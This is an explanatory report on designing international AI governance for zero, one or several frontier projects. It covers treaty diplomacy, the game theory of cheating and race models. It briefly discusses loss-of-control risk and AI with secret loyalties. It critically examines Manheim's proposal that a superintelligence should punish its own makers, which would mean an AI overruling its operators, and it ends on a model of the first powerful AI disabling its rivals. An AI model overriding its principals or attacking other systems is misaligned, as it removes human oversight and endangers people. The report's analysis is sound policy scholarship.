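# Global institutions for a stable world with zero, one or many advanced AI projects

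## The question, the terms and the state of the world in late 2026

International AI governance covers the rules, agreements and bodies through which states try to control what AI developers do across borders. For the most capable systems, almost every other choice in designing an international body depends on how many organisations may build them. States could agree to allow no advanced AI projects, one, or several. A body that enforces a worldwide ban mainly looks for hidden laboratories. If one project is permitted, the main worry is how it uses its position. If several are permitted, the body's job is closer to licensing and refereeing.

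This version of the question comes from the Future of Life Institute's *Call for proposed designs for global institutions governing AI*, which was open to applicants until 1 April 2024. It offered grants of $15,000 for designs that could "help stabilise a future with 0, 1, or more AGI projects". Applicants had to say which number they were defending and why it would keep the world secure, though the institute also accepted designs that would work for any number. The institute described a stable state as one in which AI develops at a pace set by careful risk assessment rather than competition between companies. The institute's reason for the call was that nobody had described trustworthy global governance of AI in enough detail, so people assumed it was impossible.

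### Terms

An advanced AI project is an organisation that trains general-purpose AI at or beyond the frontier, which is the level of the most capable existing systems. OpenAI qualifies, but a bank that rents OpenAI's model to answer customers' emails does not, nor does a laboratory that trains a specialised system to predict protein shapes.

In training, computers repeatedly adjust an enormous set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model does its tasks well. The weights are stored as a file, and anyone who copies that file has the model without paying to train it.

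Compute is the computing power, chiefly specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI. It matters for governance because it is hard to hide and hard to copy. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) contrasts it with the other two inputs, algorithms and data, which are easy to share or steal. Chips are physical objects with a narrow supply chain, and only one company, ASML, makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced ones. Training a model takes vastly more compute than running it, so far more actors can operate a system than can build one.

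Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled people across nearly all intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people across nearly all of that work. Writers define these terms differently, so a treaty that banned "AGI" would ban quite different things depending on whose definition it adopted. For example, the Future of Life Institute's call used "AGI" for what Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, calls "ASI", a system that outperforms every human at a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. That definition is much closer to superintelligence as defined here.

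### What is being counted

"Zero, one or many" refers to the number of projects a regime permits, which can differ from the number that exist. A worldwide ban is still a zero regime if there is one covert project (one hidden from the other parties), although the ban is failing. A regime that lets anybody compete could end up with a single project because the others ran out of money.

The number of projects also depends on what counts as one. In December 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all train models at the frontier, so a count by company gives at least three, but a count by state treats these three as one because all are American. UN Secretary-General António Guterres used both units in November when he warned that two countries and a limited number of companies hold the capacity to weaponise AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). A laboratory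 that twenty governments own jointly is formally one project, but it remains one only as long as no member government can take the model weights for itself.

Whether the unit is a company or a state has practical consequences for enforcement. Emery-Xu and colleagues observe that companies are exposed to law in a way that states are not. Even a country with almost no AI industry can fine a multinational billions of dollars, whereas states are notorious for breaking their treaties. But they also warn that building a regime may draw governments' attention to how far they lag behind companies, and that governments may then try to catch up. A treaty written to count companies could then have to cover projects run by ministries of defence.

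The position of the capability line matters just as much. A line tied to the current frontier moves whenever the frontier does. If the leading developers stopped under a worldwide halt, the frontier would stand still, and a developer some months behind could become an advanced AI project by continuing its work. A zero regime therefore needs a fixed line. One candidate is a compute cap, an agreed upper limit on the computation used to train a model or gathered in one place. Every developer that approaches the line has to stop, including those that have never been at the frontier. If the line were as high as the Future of Life Institute's definition of AGI, a world with several active frontier companies could still count as having zero AGI projects, provided they all stopped short of a system that outperforms everyone.

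### Zero, one and many

In the zero case, states agree to a halt, meaning an enforced stop to advanced AI development everywhere. The Future of Life Institute bases its version on the argument of its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, that people should not build superhuman general-purpose AI if there is no way to make it safe. On this view, nobody should run a system until somebody can prove that it will not take control away from humanity or cause a catastrophe. This requirement is a relaxation condition, meaning that the limits loosen once someone meets it, so much depends on who judges the proof. Narrow systems and controllable general-purpose models would stay in use. The idea also has support outside research institutes, judging by the headline of the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*.

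In the one-project case, only a single project is allowed to develop advanced AI. Aguirre argues that even if the system obeyed its operator perfectly, the operator would gain so much power so quickly that other governments would correctly see a threat to their existence and might try to destroy the system. The institute concludes that the great powers must either build the single AGI together from the start or place it under a new global institution right after someone produces it. The second route looks much weaker, because an actor that already holds the only AGI is no longer uncertain about who will win. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that actors accept limits most readily while they have that uncertainty, and that a company's interest in governance may shrink as its confidence grows.

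The "many" case permits several projects on agreed conditions. It is the closest of the three cases to the present situation, in which several projects exist without such conditions. Variants range from a closed club of licensed developers to open research that anyone may join. In its call, the institute offers least on this case. It says that the parties must strenuously maintain a delicate balance of power, but it mostly asks questions, such as how to divide votes ("Should Vanuatu have the same weight as Japan?") and whose values a new institution would enshrine.

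Only two of the six designs that the institute went on to fund fit clearly under one of these headings. Joshua Tan's network of publicly funded laboratories would have many projects, and Haydn Belfield's "CERN for AI", which would centralise frontier training in one facility, would have one. Belfield pairs it with an agency that would let countries accumulate large amounts of compute only if they sign up to verifiable safe practices. Joel Christoph's proposal begins at zero, with a moratorium, and moves to one when a joint project can start safely. José Villalobos Ruiz wants a treaty against misaligned AGI, meaning AGI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, which leaves open how many aligned ones there could be. Justin Bullock proposes an agency led by a US–EU–China coalition in partnership with the leading companies, which could be one project or many depending on whether you count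 the coalition or the companies. Katharina Zuegel's scheme, modelled on Fair Trade certification, would work with any number of projects above zero.

### Four regimes for military-grade AI

Emery-Xu and colleagues instead sort regimes by who enforces them (professional bodies and companies, states, or international organisations) and by when they intervene (as a technology is developed, as it spreads, or as people use it). They think self-regulation and national standards are useful but fail when the reward for cutting corners outweighs the disapproval of one's peers. For AI controlled by states' militaries, they find only four options potentially viable. The last column below matches these options to the three cases.

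| Regime | How it works | Projects permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Non-proliferation plus norms of use ("NPT+") | A few states keep the technology, the rest go without, and shared norms govern its use | Several, in a closed group |
| Verifiable limits | Inspectors monitor AI development in all nations; either states or an international body enforce the limits | Zero if the limit stops frontier work, many if it leaves room for it |
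| International monopoly | States deliberately place the cutting edge under one organisation | One, jointly governed |
| Hegemony | One actor pulls ahead through scale or a growing lead, or locks in a temporary advantage | One, answerable to nobody else |

The three cases (zero, one or many advanced AI projects) match the regimes only loosely. Verifiable limits can serve two of the cases, and the one-project case covers two regimes that have almost nothing in common politically.

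Emery-Xu and colleagues find that non-proliferation, the first row, is the only multilateral model with a strong precedent, the nuclear regime, although AI may spread more easily than nuclear weapons did. Verifiable limits would address more of the risks, but they found no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology for which they had no ready substitute. This lack of precedent is especially discouraging for the zero case. Inspection also poses a technical problem, because a cyber weapon is compromised once an inspector has seen it, whereas an inspector can count shells without making them less useful.

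An international monopoly would need less invasive monitoring, partly because a large enough lead might deter rivals without coercion, but it would require countries to give up sovereignty. Many thinkers of the early nuclear era preferred this solution for the bomb. Hegemony needs no treaty, and the paper calls it "perhaps not unlikely". The paper notes that the United States could have tried something similar during its brief nuclear monopoly, and argues that there is no reason to expect the same restraint from whoever gains a monopoly on advanced AI. It does not choose among the other three options, saying it is too soon to tell which is best.

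### The starting point

No binding international limit on advanced AI development exists in December 2026. The strongest public models come from American companies, and the best Chinese developers are some months behind. The main recent step inside the United States is a voluntary agreement, signed in September by a number of top executives whom President Donald Trump had gathered. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes the agreement as focused mainly on self-regulation. It also reports that the industry is split, with executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX urging a slowdown while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want development to continue at full speed. Some companies have proposed shared limits of their own.

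The Future of Life Institute's *Global Governance of AI*, a comparison of current efforts, lists dozens of proposed institutions, of which at most two had been built: the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both have since begun work. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). The same day, the panel warned in a preliminary report that safeguards were not keeping pace with capabilities. The panel supplies evidence and the Dialogue lets every country take part, but neither can order a company to do anything.

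### The diplomacy of autumn 2026

The initiatives that followed all assume there will be several AI projects. None proposes how many there should be or sets a limit that developers may not exceed. The closest to such a limit is a joint statement issued on 21 September by leaders from twenty states and the European Commission. The statement, published in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), invites UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds. Convening states would not in itself stop development. The signatories included Germany, Kenya and Singapore, but not the United States, China, Britain or France.

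France's own effort, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, followed on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first signatories as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, ten companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral, and four civil society groups. A day later, the list in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and dropped the company Sakana AI. allAfrica reported that by 23 November President Emmanuel Macron claimed the backing of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

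The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publication of the non-sensitive results, and faster sharing of information about serious incidents. The most concrete commitment is that developers will put in place mechanisms to shut down their models, including during training and internal use. The commitment on outside testing is weaker, since developers need to support it only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". There is no deadline or penalty. The Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include the word "verification" among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian version leaves it out.

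Who has not signed the Paris Call matters as much as its wording. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussions. Two of the leading American companies have signed without the government that has authority over them, which is another instance of the counting problem. Macron has since argued that agreeing to the principles should be a condition of market access. If enough large markets adopted that condition, Google and Meta would have a reason to sign.

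On 23 November, at the close of a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, Guterres asked UN member states to begin discussions on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that cannot afford these measures. He said states should finish within a year and back the framework with credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that states should also agree on common methods to verify risks, and that AI companies should face the same accountability as makers of aircraft and medicines, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

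The call does not specify who would carry out the oversight or what happens when a model fails its evaluation, and it does not ask for a halt. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Guterres argued in September that isolated and unverifiable voluntary pauses would not solve the problem. This argument supports verification whatever the number of projects. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so the one-year deadline will arrive under his successor.

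States without a frontier company had their own demands at Bridgetown. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted foreign models to be sold only with a "kill switch" that would let a government cut off access in an emergency. Participants also proposed shared regional pools of chips to give every country a basic level of compute. Any institution that restricts frontier development will have to respond to such requests, because it will be asking these governments to accept that they will never join the frontier.

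Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) reported on 9 November that Britain wanted to take international AI norms to the G20, the group of large economies, in 2027. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) that Britain would use its G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The proposal has no signatories so far and no announced cap on capability or compute. Its advantage over the Paris Call is that the United States and China both belong to the G20. But the G20 works by consensus, so either country could block terms it dislikes.

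## What makes an international AI agreement hold or break

No police force enforces agreements between states, so an agreement lasts only while each party would rather keep it than break it. It is stable today if no party would gain by cheating while the others comply, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. Emery-Xu and colleagues call it "dynamically stable" if that remains true as technology improves and power shifts.

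An agreement that suits its members when they sign it can fail when circumstances change. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited defences against nuclear missiles at a time when such defences would hardly have changed the strategic balance. The United States withdrew once the technology began to look workable. Agreements can also weaken after they have served their purpose. Western states ran strict export controls during the Cold War, then replaced them with the looser Wassenaar Arrangement when the threat behind them faded.

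Stable does not mean good. An unrestricted race can be stable too, because a state that stops alone only falls behind.

### When cheating pays

The numbers in this example are invented. A state that complies with an AI agreement gets a benefit worth 10. If it cheats and succeeds, it gets 40. If the others catch it in time, it loses 20. Call the probability of timely detection q. Cheating then pays when

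40(1 − q) − 20q > 10,

which simplifies to q < 0.5. Inspectors who would catch a cheat more than half the time are good enough. Now raise the prize for successful cheating from 40 to 100 and leave everything else alone. The threshold rises to 0.75, so inspectors who catch 60% of cheats were adequate before and no longer are.

In general, the detection rate has to exceed (prize − value of complying) / (prize + penalty). With the prize at 100, raising the penalty from 20 to 80 or the value of complying from 10 to 40 also brings this threshold back down to 0.5. Penalties and benefits can therefore make up for weak inspection, up to a point. But at a prize of 1,000, with the original penalty and benefit, the threshold is 0.97, which no inspectorate can meet. Governments would face roughly this situation if they came to believe that the first superintelligence would bring its owner lasting dominance.

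Published models differ on how likely detection must be to deter cheating, depending on how much they assume a successful cheat gains. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models two rival powers that have paused frontier development and pay for monitoring. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 from mutual restraint, 3.2 from a successful secret advance and 1.0 from an open race. A power caught cheating also gets 1.0, because its rival restarts development. A detection chance of about 32% is enough to deter cheating, because a successful secret advance is worth only a little more than complying. But at that level, a state that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time, so a government that fears irrational or overconfident rivals will want far more monitoring than deterrence alone requires. Gan chose these payoffs for illustration and says that no evidence guides the values behind them.

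Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, include the danger of the race itself. Their report concerns tamper-resistant modules on AI chips that could prove what the chips have been used for. They set the value of mutual compliance at 1 and the value of losing a race at 0, the same as a catastrophe. An agreement is stable if

U × (1 − d) × w < 1,

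where U is the value of winning the race, d the probability that the race ends in catastrophe for everyone, and w the probability that whoever defects first goes on to win. If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, nobody gains by defecting unless the first defector has at least a 74% chance of winning. If winning is worth 2, that figure drops to 56%.

Aarne and Petrie add that when the risk of catastrophe, d, is high enough, cooperation is stable however likely the defector is to win. They give the cut-off as 1/U, where U is the value of winning, but their inequality implies 1 − 1/U. The difference is large when the prize is very valuable. If winning is worth 4, the published cut-off is a 25% risk and the correct one is 75%. They also concede that states would probably rather lose to a human rival than to a runaway AI. That preference makes defection more tempting, because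 losing the race is then less bad for a defector.

### Five questions for any regime

These models depend on probabilities that nobody can measure directly. Emery-Xu and colleagues break the problem into five questions that officials could try to answer. They ask these questions about regimes based on verification, and they think the same security concerns apply to an international monopoly.

How long a violation stays hidden depends partly on how the rules are written and how much hardware is unaccounted for. A rule that allows some uses of a computer and bans others invites argument and slows detection, whereas a compute cap gives inspectors something they can recognise. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million relevant chips produced can be traced to the company that owns them. After further tracing, perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for, which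 sets a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. A facility equivalent to 100,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip) would be difficult to hide, but a hidden one cannot be ruled out.

**Breakout time** is the period between when a violator starts to cheat and when it gains a decisive advantage. The size of a visible lead is a poor guide to it. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, because most of the follower's progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and fewer of those are left to learn as the gap closes.

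The breakout time also shrinks during a pause. Gan assumes that the world's stock of compute keeps doubling every six months throughout, so a secret project that starts later has more computing power. Deterring it takes more monitoring, which at some point costs more than the agreement is worth to the parties. The table shows this for a planned 36-month pause. Monitoring is measured as the average number of times a month that inspectors would uncover an ongoing covert project. The most either side would pay for is 0.056 times a month.

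| Months into the pause | Months a secret project needs to catch up | Monitoring needed to deter it | Worth the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | No |

On these assumptions, the agreement stops being worth its cost just before month 19, even though neither side has changed its behaviour. An inspectorate that reliably finds covert projects within ten months is fast enough at the start but too slow a year later. The exact date should not be taken literally, because halving the cost of monitoring moves it to month 32, and doubling the cost means the agreement never starts. It is more reliable to conclude that the agreement becomes less worthwhile over time, and that also freezing the stock of chips would stop this decline, which in the model happens only because compute grows. Better algorithms could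 restart the decline, since, as Emery-Xu and colleagues point out, the computing power needed for a given training run falls significantly every year.

Discovering a violation is useless unless other states can stop the violator before breakout. They need to be confident that they could disrupt a forbidden programme, by conventional force if necessary, and they need to be willing to do it. In Gan's game, a government can respond only by restarting its own development, which it will do only if the position it recovers is worth more than the added cost and risk.

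When Gan uses the underlying scenario's catastrophe risks, about 2% for a full pause and 80% for a race, the victim of cheating would rather stay paused than join the race. The cheat can foresee this, so the threat to restart does not deter it. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race more survivable, and by month 10.4 the breakout time has become too short for the threat to work. Aarne and Petrie conclude that danger makes agreements sturdier, but they assume that the victim always races once it detects a defection. Gan's result suggests that this assumption is weakest when the technology is most dangerous. If states believe that a race would probably kill everyone, they need a way to punish cheating other than racing.

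Emery-Xu and colleagues want designers to make sure that, if an agreement collapses, the major powers would be no worse off than before they signed, both in how much compute they have left and in how exposed their data centres are to attack. Aarne and Petrie warn that if an agreement relies on inspection alone, every party keeps large numbers of unrestricted chips, which it could turn to forbidden work on the day the deal ends. Building the rules into the chips would prevent this, but a state that found a way around them would gain an even larger advantage, because its rivals' chips would still be restricted.

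*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that the breakdown of an AI deal between the United States and China is a larger and more underrated risk than covert projects. Its writer also helped write Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for such a deal. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the plan addresses this risk by making progress reversible. If the deal fails, the compute built since it began is destroyed. That would leave both sides roughly where they started, provided the destruction works on both sides at once.

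A stable agreement is no use if nobody will enter it. In Gan's game, racing remains an equilibrium even after both sides have agreed to monitoring. The leader is usually harder to persuade, because limits tend to reduce its advantage. Leaders may also overestimate their lead, as President Harry Truman did when he insisted that the Soviet Union would "never" build an atomic bomb. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a leader might join even with an 80% chance of winning the race. Under their condition, if winning is worth 1.5 times as much as the agreement, the leader would have to put the risk of catastrophe above about 17%. If its estimate is lower, the others would have to offer concessions.

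States may be most willing to sign an AI agreement when the race is close, which may also be when the agreement needs the most inspection. Emery-Xu and colleagues stress that states are willing to accept limits while the winner is still uncertain, but close rivals also make an agreement harder to keep. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also finds that the temptation to race is strongest when two states are nearly level.

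### Why the threat of later retaliation may fail

Most cooperation between rivals depends on reciprocity. In tit-for-tat, each side cooperates as long as the other does and retaliates when the other stops. This works because the two sides expect to keep dealing with each other.

Suppose the invented payoffs from earlier recur every year. A state that complies gets 10 a year. A state that cheats gets 40 in the first year and nothing afterwards, because the others stop cooperating with it. The two are level after four years, and the state that complied is ahead from the fifth year on. Any government that expects the arrangement to last therefore has a good reason to comply, even if nobody discovers cheating until the year is over.

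Suppose that one successful violation gives the cheat such a large lead in AI that nobody can challenge it afterwards. It then collects 40 every year. The victim still has every reason to retaliate but no longer can, so the threat of retaliation does not deter the cheat. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare this to the first state to get nuclear weapons in a world without them. More patience or a longer treaty does not help. The response has to come before the violation succeeds, which is why their first three questions are all about time.

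Advanced AI may not work like this. In Gan's calibration, a follower that cheats throughout a 36-month pause overtakes the frozen leader, but the leader still reaches the final milestone (AI that surpasses human scientists in every field) first, because it develops much faster once it restarts. The follower's temporary lead is decisive only if the follower can use it to do something irreversible, such as disabling the leader's data centres. The value of cheating also depends on how many others already have the technology. The tenth country to acquire nuclear weapons changes the balance of power far less than the first did. Ordinary reciprocity is therefore more likely to work in a regime with several capable projects than under a halt, where one covert project might be the only one in the world.

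### Manheim's proposal: let the future AI punish

*Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (Manheim, 2026) proposes a way to punish a successful defector if the victims cannot. There would be a broad public agreement that anyone who defects should lose more than they gained by it, and the superintelligence that the defector builds would carry out the punishment.

Manheim reasons that a system with roughly human values would understand treachery. If enough people had endorsed the norm beforehand, it would appear in the system's training data, and the developer would find it nearly impossible to hide. The system could then punish the people who broke an agreement to create it, or refuse to reward them. Anyone planning to cheat would have to take this into account. The norm would reinforce states' other treaties without setting limits of its own or needing new inspectors.

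In the invented example, suppose a successful cheat gains 40 and then, with probability r, loses 50 to the system it has built. If inspectors never catch anyone, r has to exceed 0.6 before cheating is no longer worthwhile. If inspectors catch 30% of cheats, r needs to be only about 0.34. So even an uncertain threat of this loss could help deter cheating when inspection is mediocre.

But r is the cheating government's own estimate, and that government also trains the system. A government that breaks a treaty to get ahead presumably wants a system that obeys it, and will try to train one. Manheim accepts that a system might be loyal to its makers and indifferent to their broken promises, but replies that building one would be disastrous for them because it would not be trustworthy. This is the weakest step in the argument, because a ministry of defence would probably trust an AI that follows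 orders more than one that might punish the ministry on behalf of foreigners.

A halt raises a second difficulty. States would agree to stop because they could not be sure what a superintelligence would value, yet the threat that it would punish violators works only if it turns out to value fairness. An AI that overrules its operators to enforce a treaty is also uncomfortably close to what many safety agreements are meant to prevent. And once the system exists, deterrence has already failed, so the system would need some reason to punish anyone.

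The milder half of the proposal is easier to believe. A well-aligned system might decline to give its makers more than a fair share, which would require no revenge and would remove much of what they stood to gain. Manheim claims only that the norm would shift incentives "at least marginally", which seems right. The norm is easy to declare, but no government should accept weaker inspection because of it.

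### A checklist

What counts as cheating depends on how many projects a regime permits. Under a halt, it is any advanced AI project. Under a monopoly, it could be a rival project outside, a member state that takes the model weights, or managers who exceed their mandate. Where several projects are allowed, it could be a licensed developer that breaks its conditions or an unlicensed one that never applied. The same questions apply to each:

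1. Can inspectors recognise a violation from things they can observe, without having to judge its purpose?
2. Add the time needed to discover a violation, confirm it, agree on a response and carry it out. Is the total shorter than the breakout time of the most capable party?
3. On what date does the answer to the previous question change, given expected growth in compute and better algorithms? The agreement should tighten, expire or come up for renegotiation before then.
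4. Is the chance of timely detection high enough when the prize is valued as an ambitious government would value it?
5. When the moment comes, would the injured parties really carry out the punishment, or would they be better off doing nothing?
6. If the agreement ended tomorrow, which party would be worse off than if it had never signed?
7. What does the current leader get for joining now, while it still thinks it might win?
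8. Does the agreement still hold if the cheat's own AI does exactly what the cheat tells it to do?

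## How the risks change with the number of projects

No number of advanced AI projects is safest in every respect. Going from many projects to one should reduce accidents and racing, but it gives one organisation power that nobody can match. Going from one to zero removes that organisation, provided nobody continues in secret. People who disagree about the right number often accept most of this but differ over which danger is larger.

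### Accidents and loss of control

Suppose, for illustration, that each project independently has a 2% chance of causing a global disaster, for example by losing control of its AI. The chance that n projects all avoid disaster is 0.98ⁿ, so the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. This is 2% for one project, about 10% for five and about 33% for twenty.

A halt can still leave some risk of disaster, because somebody may run a covert project. If the chance of that is one in five, and a hurried project with no outside advice has a 10% chance of disaster, the total risk is 2%, the same as for one careful project in the open. Many people might try this. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on AGI in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns, though most of the programmes presumably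 lacked the compute for a frontier model.

The calculation for five or twenty projects assumes that their risks are independent, which they are not. Developers use similar training methods and hire each other's staff, so they probably share blind spots. If the only cause of disaster were a flaw common to every project, twenty projects would be no more likely than one to cause a disaster, because all would fail or none would. But if they did fail, nobody would have a sound system to help with the damage. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a similar problem among users, in which a fault in one model can affect both finance and healthcare when they rely on the same few models.

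Race pressure raises the total risk above the sum of the risks the projects would pose without it. If five rivals hurry each other until each has a 4% chance of disaster, the total is 18%. Mutual checking lowers the risk, since competitors have both the skill and the motive to find faults in each other's systems. For five projects to be as safe as one, though, checking would have to cut each project's risk from 2% to 0.4%, and for twenty projects, to 0.1%. Matching the safety of a single project this way would be difficult, unless a single project with no competent critics has a risk well above 2%.

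### Racing

Nobody races openly under a halt, and a single project has no competitor unless an outsider starts one. With several projects, the effect of competition depends on how much safety each gives up to get ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the standard model of this. In the model, only the team that finishes first can cause a disaster, so extra teams affect the risk only by changing how all the teams behave.

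Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, capability decides the race, so a team gains little by lowering s.

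When teams do not know anyone's capability, including their own, a team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing to a safe rival. But lower safety also makes disaster more likely in cases where the team would have won anyway. With n teams, the expected loss from this is only ε/n, because each team has a 1/n chance of winning. The two effects balance at s = μ/(en), so the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

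The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with e at 1 and μ at 2.

| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 20 | 90% | 90% | 90% |

More teams almost always means more danger. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With e at 0.5 and μ at 5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five, then rises to 55% with twenty. It falls at first because the best of five teams is probably good enough to win without skimping on safety.

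The table also shows that the race is more dangerous when teams know how capable they or their rivals are, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team that learns it is weak takes risks to compensate, and so does a leader that sees a rival close behind. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that everyone is safest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself.

The percentages mean little. In the model, a team with no rivals would choose total safety, which removes all risk, so the model's assumptions make a monopoly harmless. The model leaves out honest mistakes and what the winner does with a system that works.

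The finding about secrecy also depends on an assumption that Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, showed to be too strong. In the older model the highest score wins for certain. They add luck, using a number m for how decisive a lead is. State 1 beats state 2 with probability

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)),

where k is each state's capability minus its safety and e is here the mathematical constant 2.718. If one state leads by 0.1, it wins 52% of the time when m is 1, 65% when m is 6 and 88% when m is 20. The model of Armstrong and colleagues is the extreme case in which m is infinite.

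Races generally become more dangerous as m rises, because a higher m makes a small lead worth more. Openness can help, because a state that learns it is far behind may stop taking risks, but it can also hurt, because two states that learn they are level cut corners. In the main example of Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, open information is safer than secrecy when m is below about 6 and more dangerous above it. Secrecy did harm in the missile race of the late 1950s, when the United States believed Soviet boasts and raced to catch up. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. In the space race, where the gap really was small, openness did harm because the public launch of Sputnik made the Americans hurry.

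In a variant of the model, the loser's carelessness also contributes to the disaster, as it would if the runner-up were running dangerous tests too. The risk goes up again, because part of the benefit of each state's caution now goes to its rival. This variant is closer to a world with several frontier projects, any of which could have an accident. However, the model has only two states, so it does not show how much risk more states would add.

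*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) varies the number of firms in a model where each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of doom rises. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects to lose more than it gains from reaching AGI, because a rival's disaster would ruin them whether they raced or not. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls a similar situation the "suicide region".

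The critical number also matters for compute caps. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the authors' policy school, giving each firm more resources can make AGI safer when there are few firms, because they spend some of the extra on safety. A tight cap on a small club of developers could therefore delay AGI but make it more dangerous. When there are many firms, extra resources make AGI less safe, so a cap looks better.

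*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that at Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both favoured a pause if every competitor joined in. The paper models when two competing firms would stop. In this model, a firm keeps going as long as another month of progress adds more to its future profits, in percentage terms, than to the chance of disaster. Two firms always push the technology at least as far as a monopolist would. If each can see immediately that the other has stopped, both eventually stop, because each knows that the other will stop in response. If they find out too slowly, neither may ever stop.

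Trust matters as much as inspection. When each firm thinks its rival may be determined never to stop, both race until disaster strikes. At middling levels of trust, somewhat faster monitoring can do harm, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than stop first. Only very fast monitoring fixes this. Fudenberg and Koh assume that stopping is permanent, which makes stopping first riskier than it would be under a treaty that lets a state restart if others cheat.

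These two lines of work are about different kinds of information. Knowing how capable a rival is can make a close race worse, while knowing whether it has stopped makes stopping possible. An inspectorate could provide only the second kind of information by reporting just whether each project is within the limits and keeping its capability measurements confidential.

### Theft, misuse, seizure of power and war

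Existing models remain on servers after a halt, and they are still worth stealing because a stolen model would give a covert project a head start. With one active project, there are fewer places to break into and more money to defend them. But Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson argue in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that a single project would attract more serious attacks, and earlier ones. They add that it might have so many buildings and employees that it offered more ways in than several small projects together. They expect one project to keep the weights from most thieves, but perhaps not from China, which has the resources to keep trying and would have more reason to.

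The risk of misuse rises with the number of projects, because someone who wants help with a biological weapon needs to find only one with poor safeguards. *To regulate or not* (2019), an earlier model of the AI race, similarly finds that a larger group of developers is more likely to include one that ignores safety, and that this developer wins. A single project could apply the same safeguards to everybody. Under a halt, the most dangerous models would never be built, but nobody could recall open models that people have already downloaded.

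By contrast, the risk that somebody seizes power is highest with one project. A sole project can keep its best system for itself because it doesn't need to sell it to keep up with competitors. Fewer outside experts would also be able to discover a secret loyalty, meaning AI that covertly serves a particular person. A halt avoids this risk unless a covert project succeeds, in which case its owner would have no rivals.

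Several projects do not necessarily remain several. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, two philosophers, model what happens if the first powerful AI tries to disable the rest. It ends up alone if

attack time < lag + defence time,

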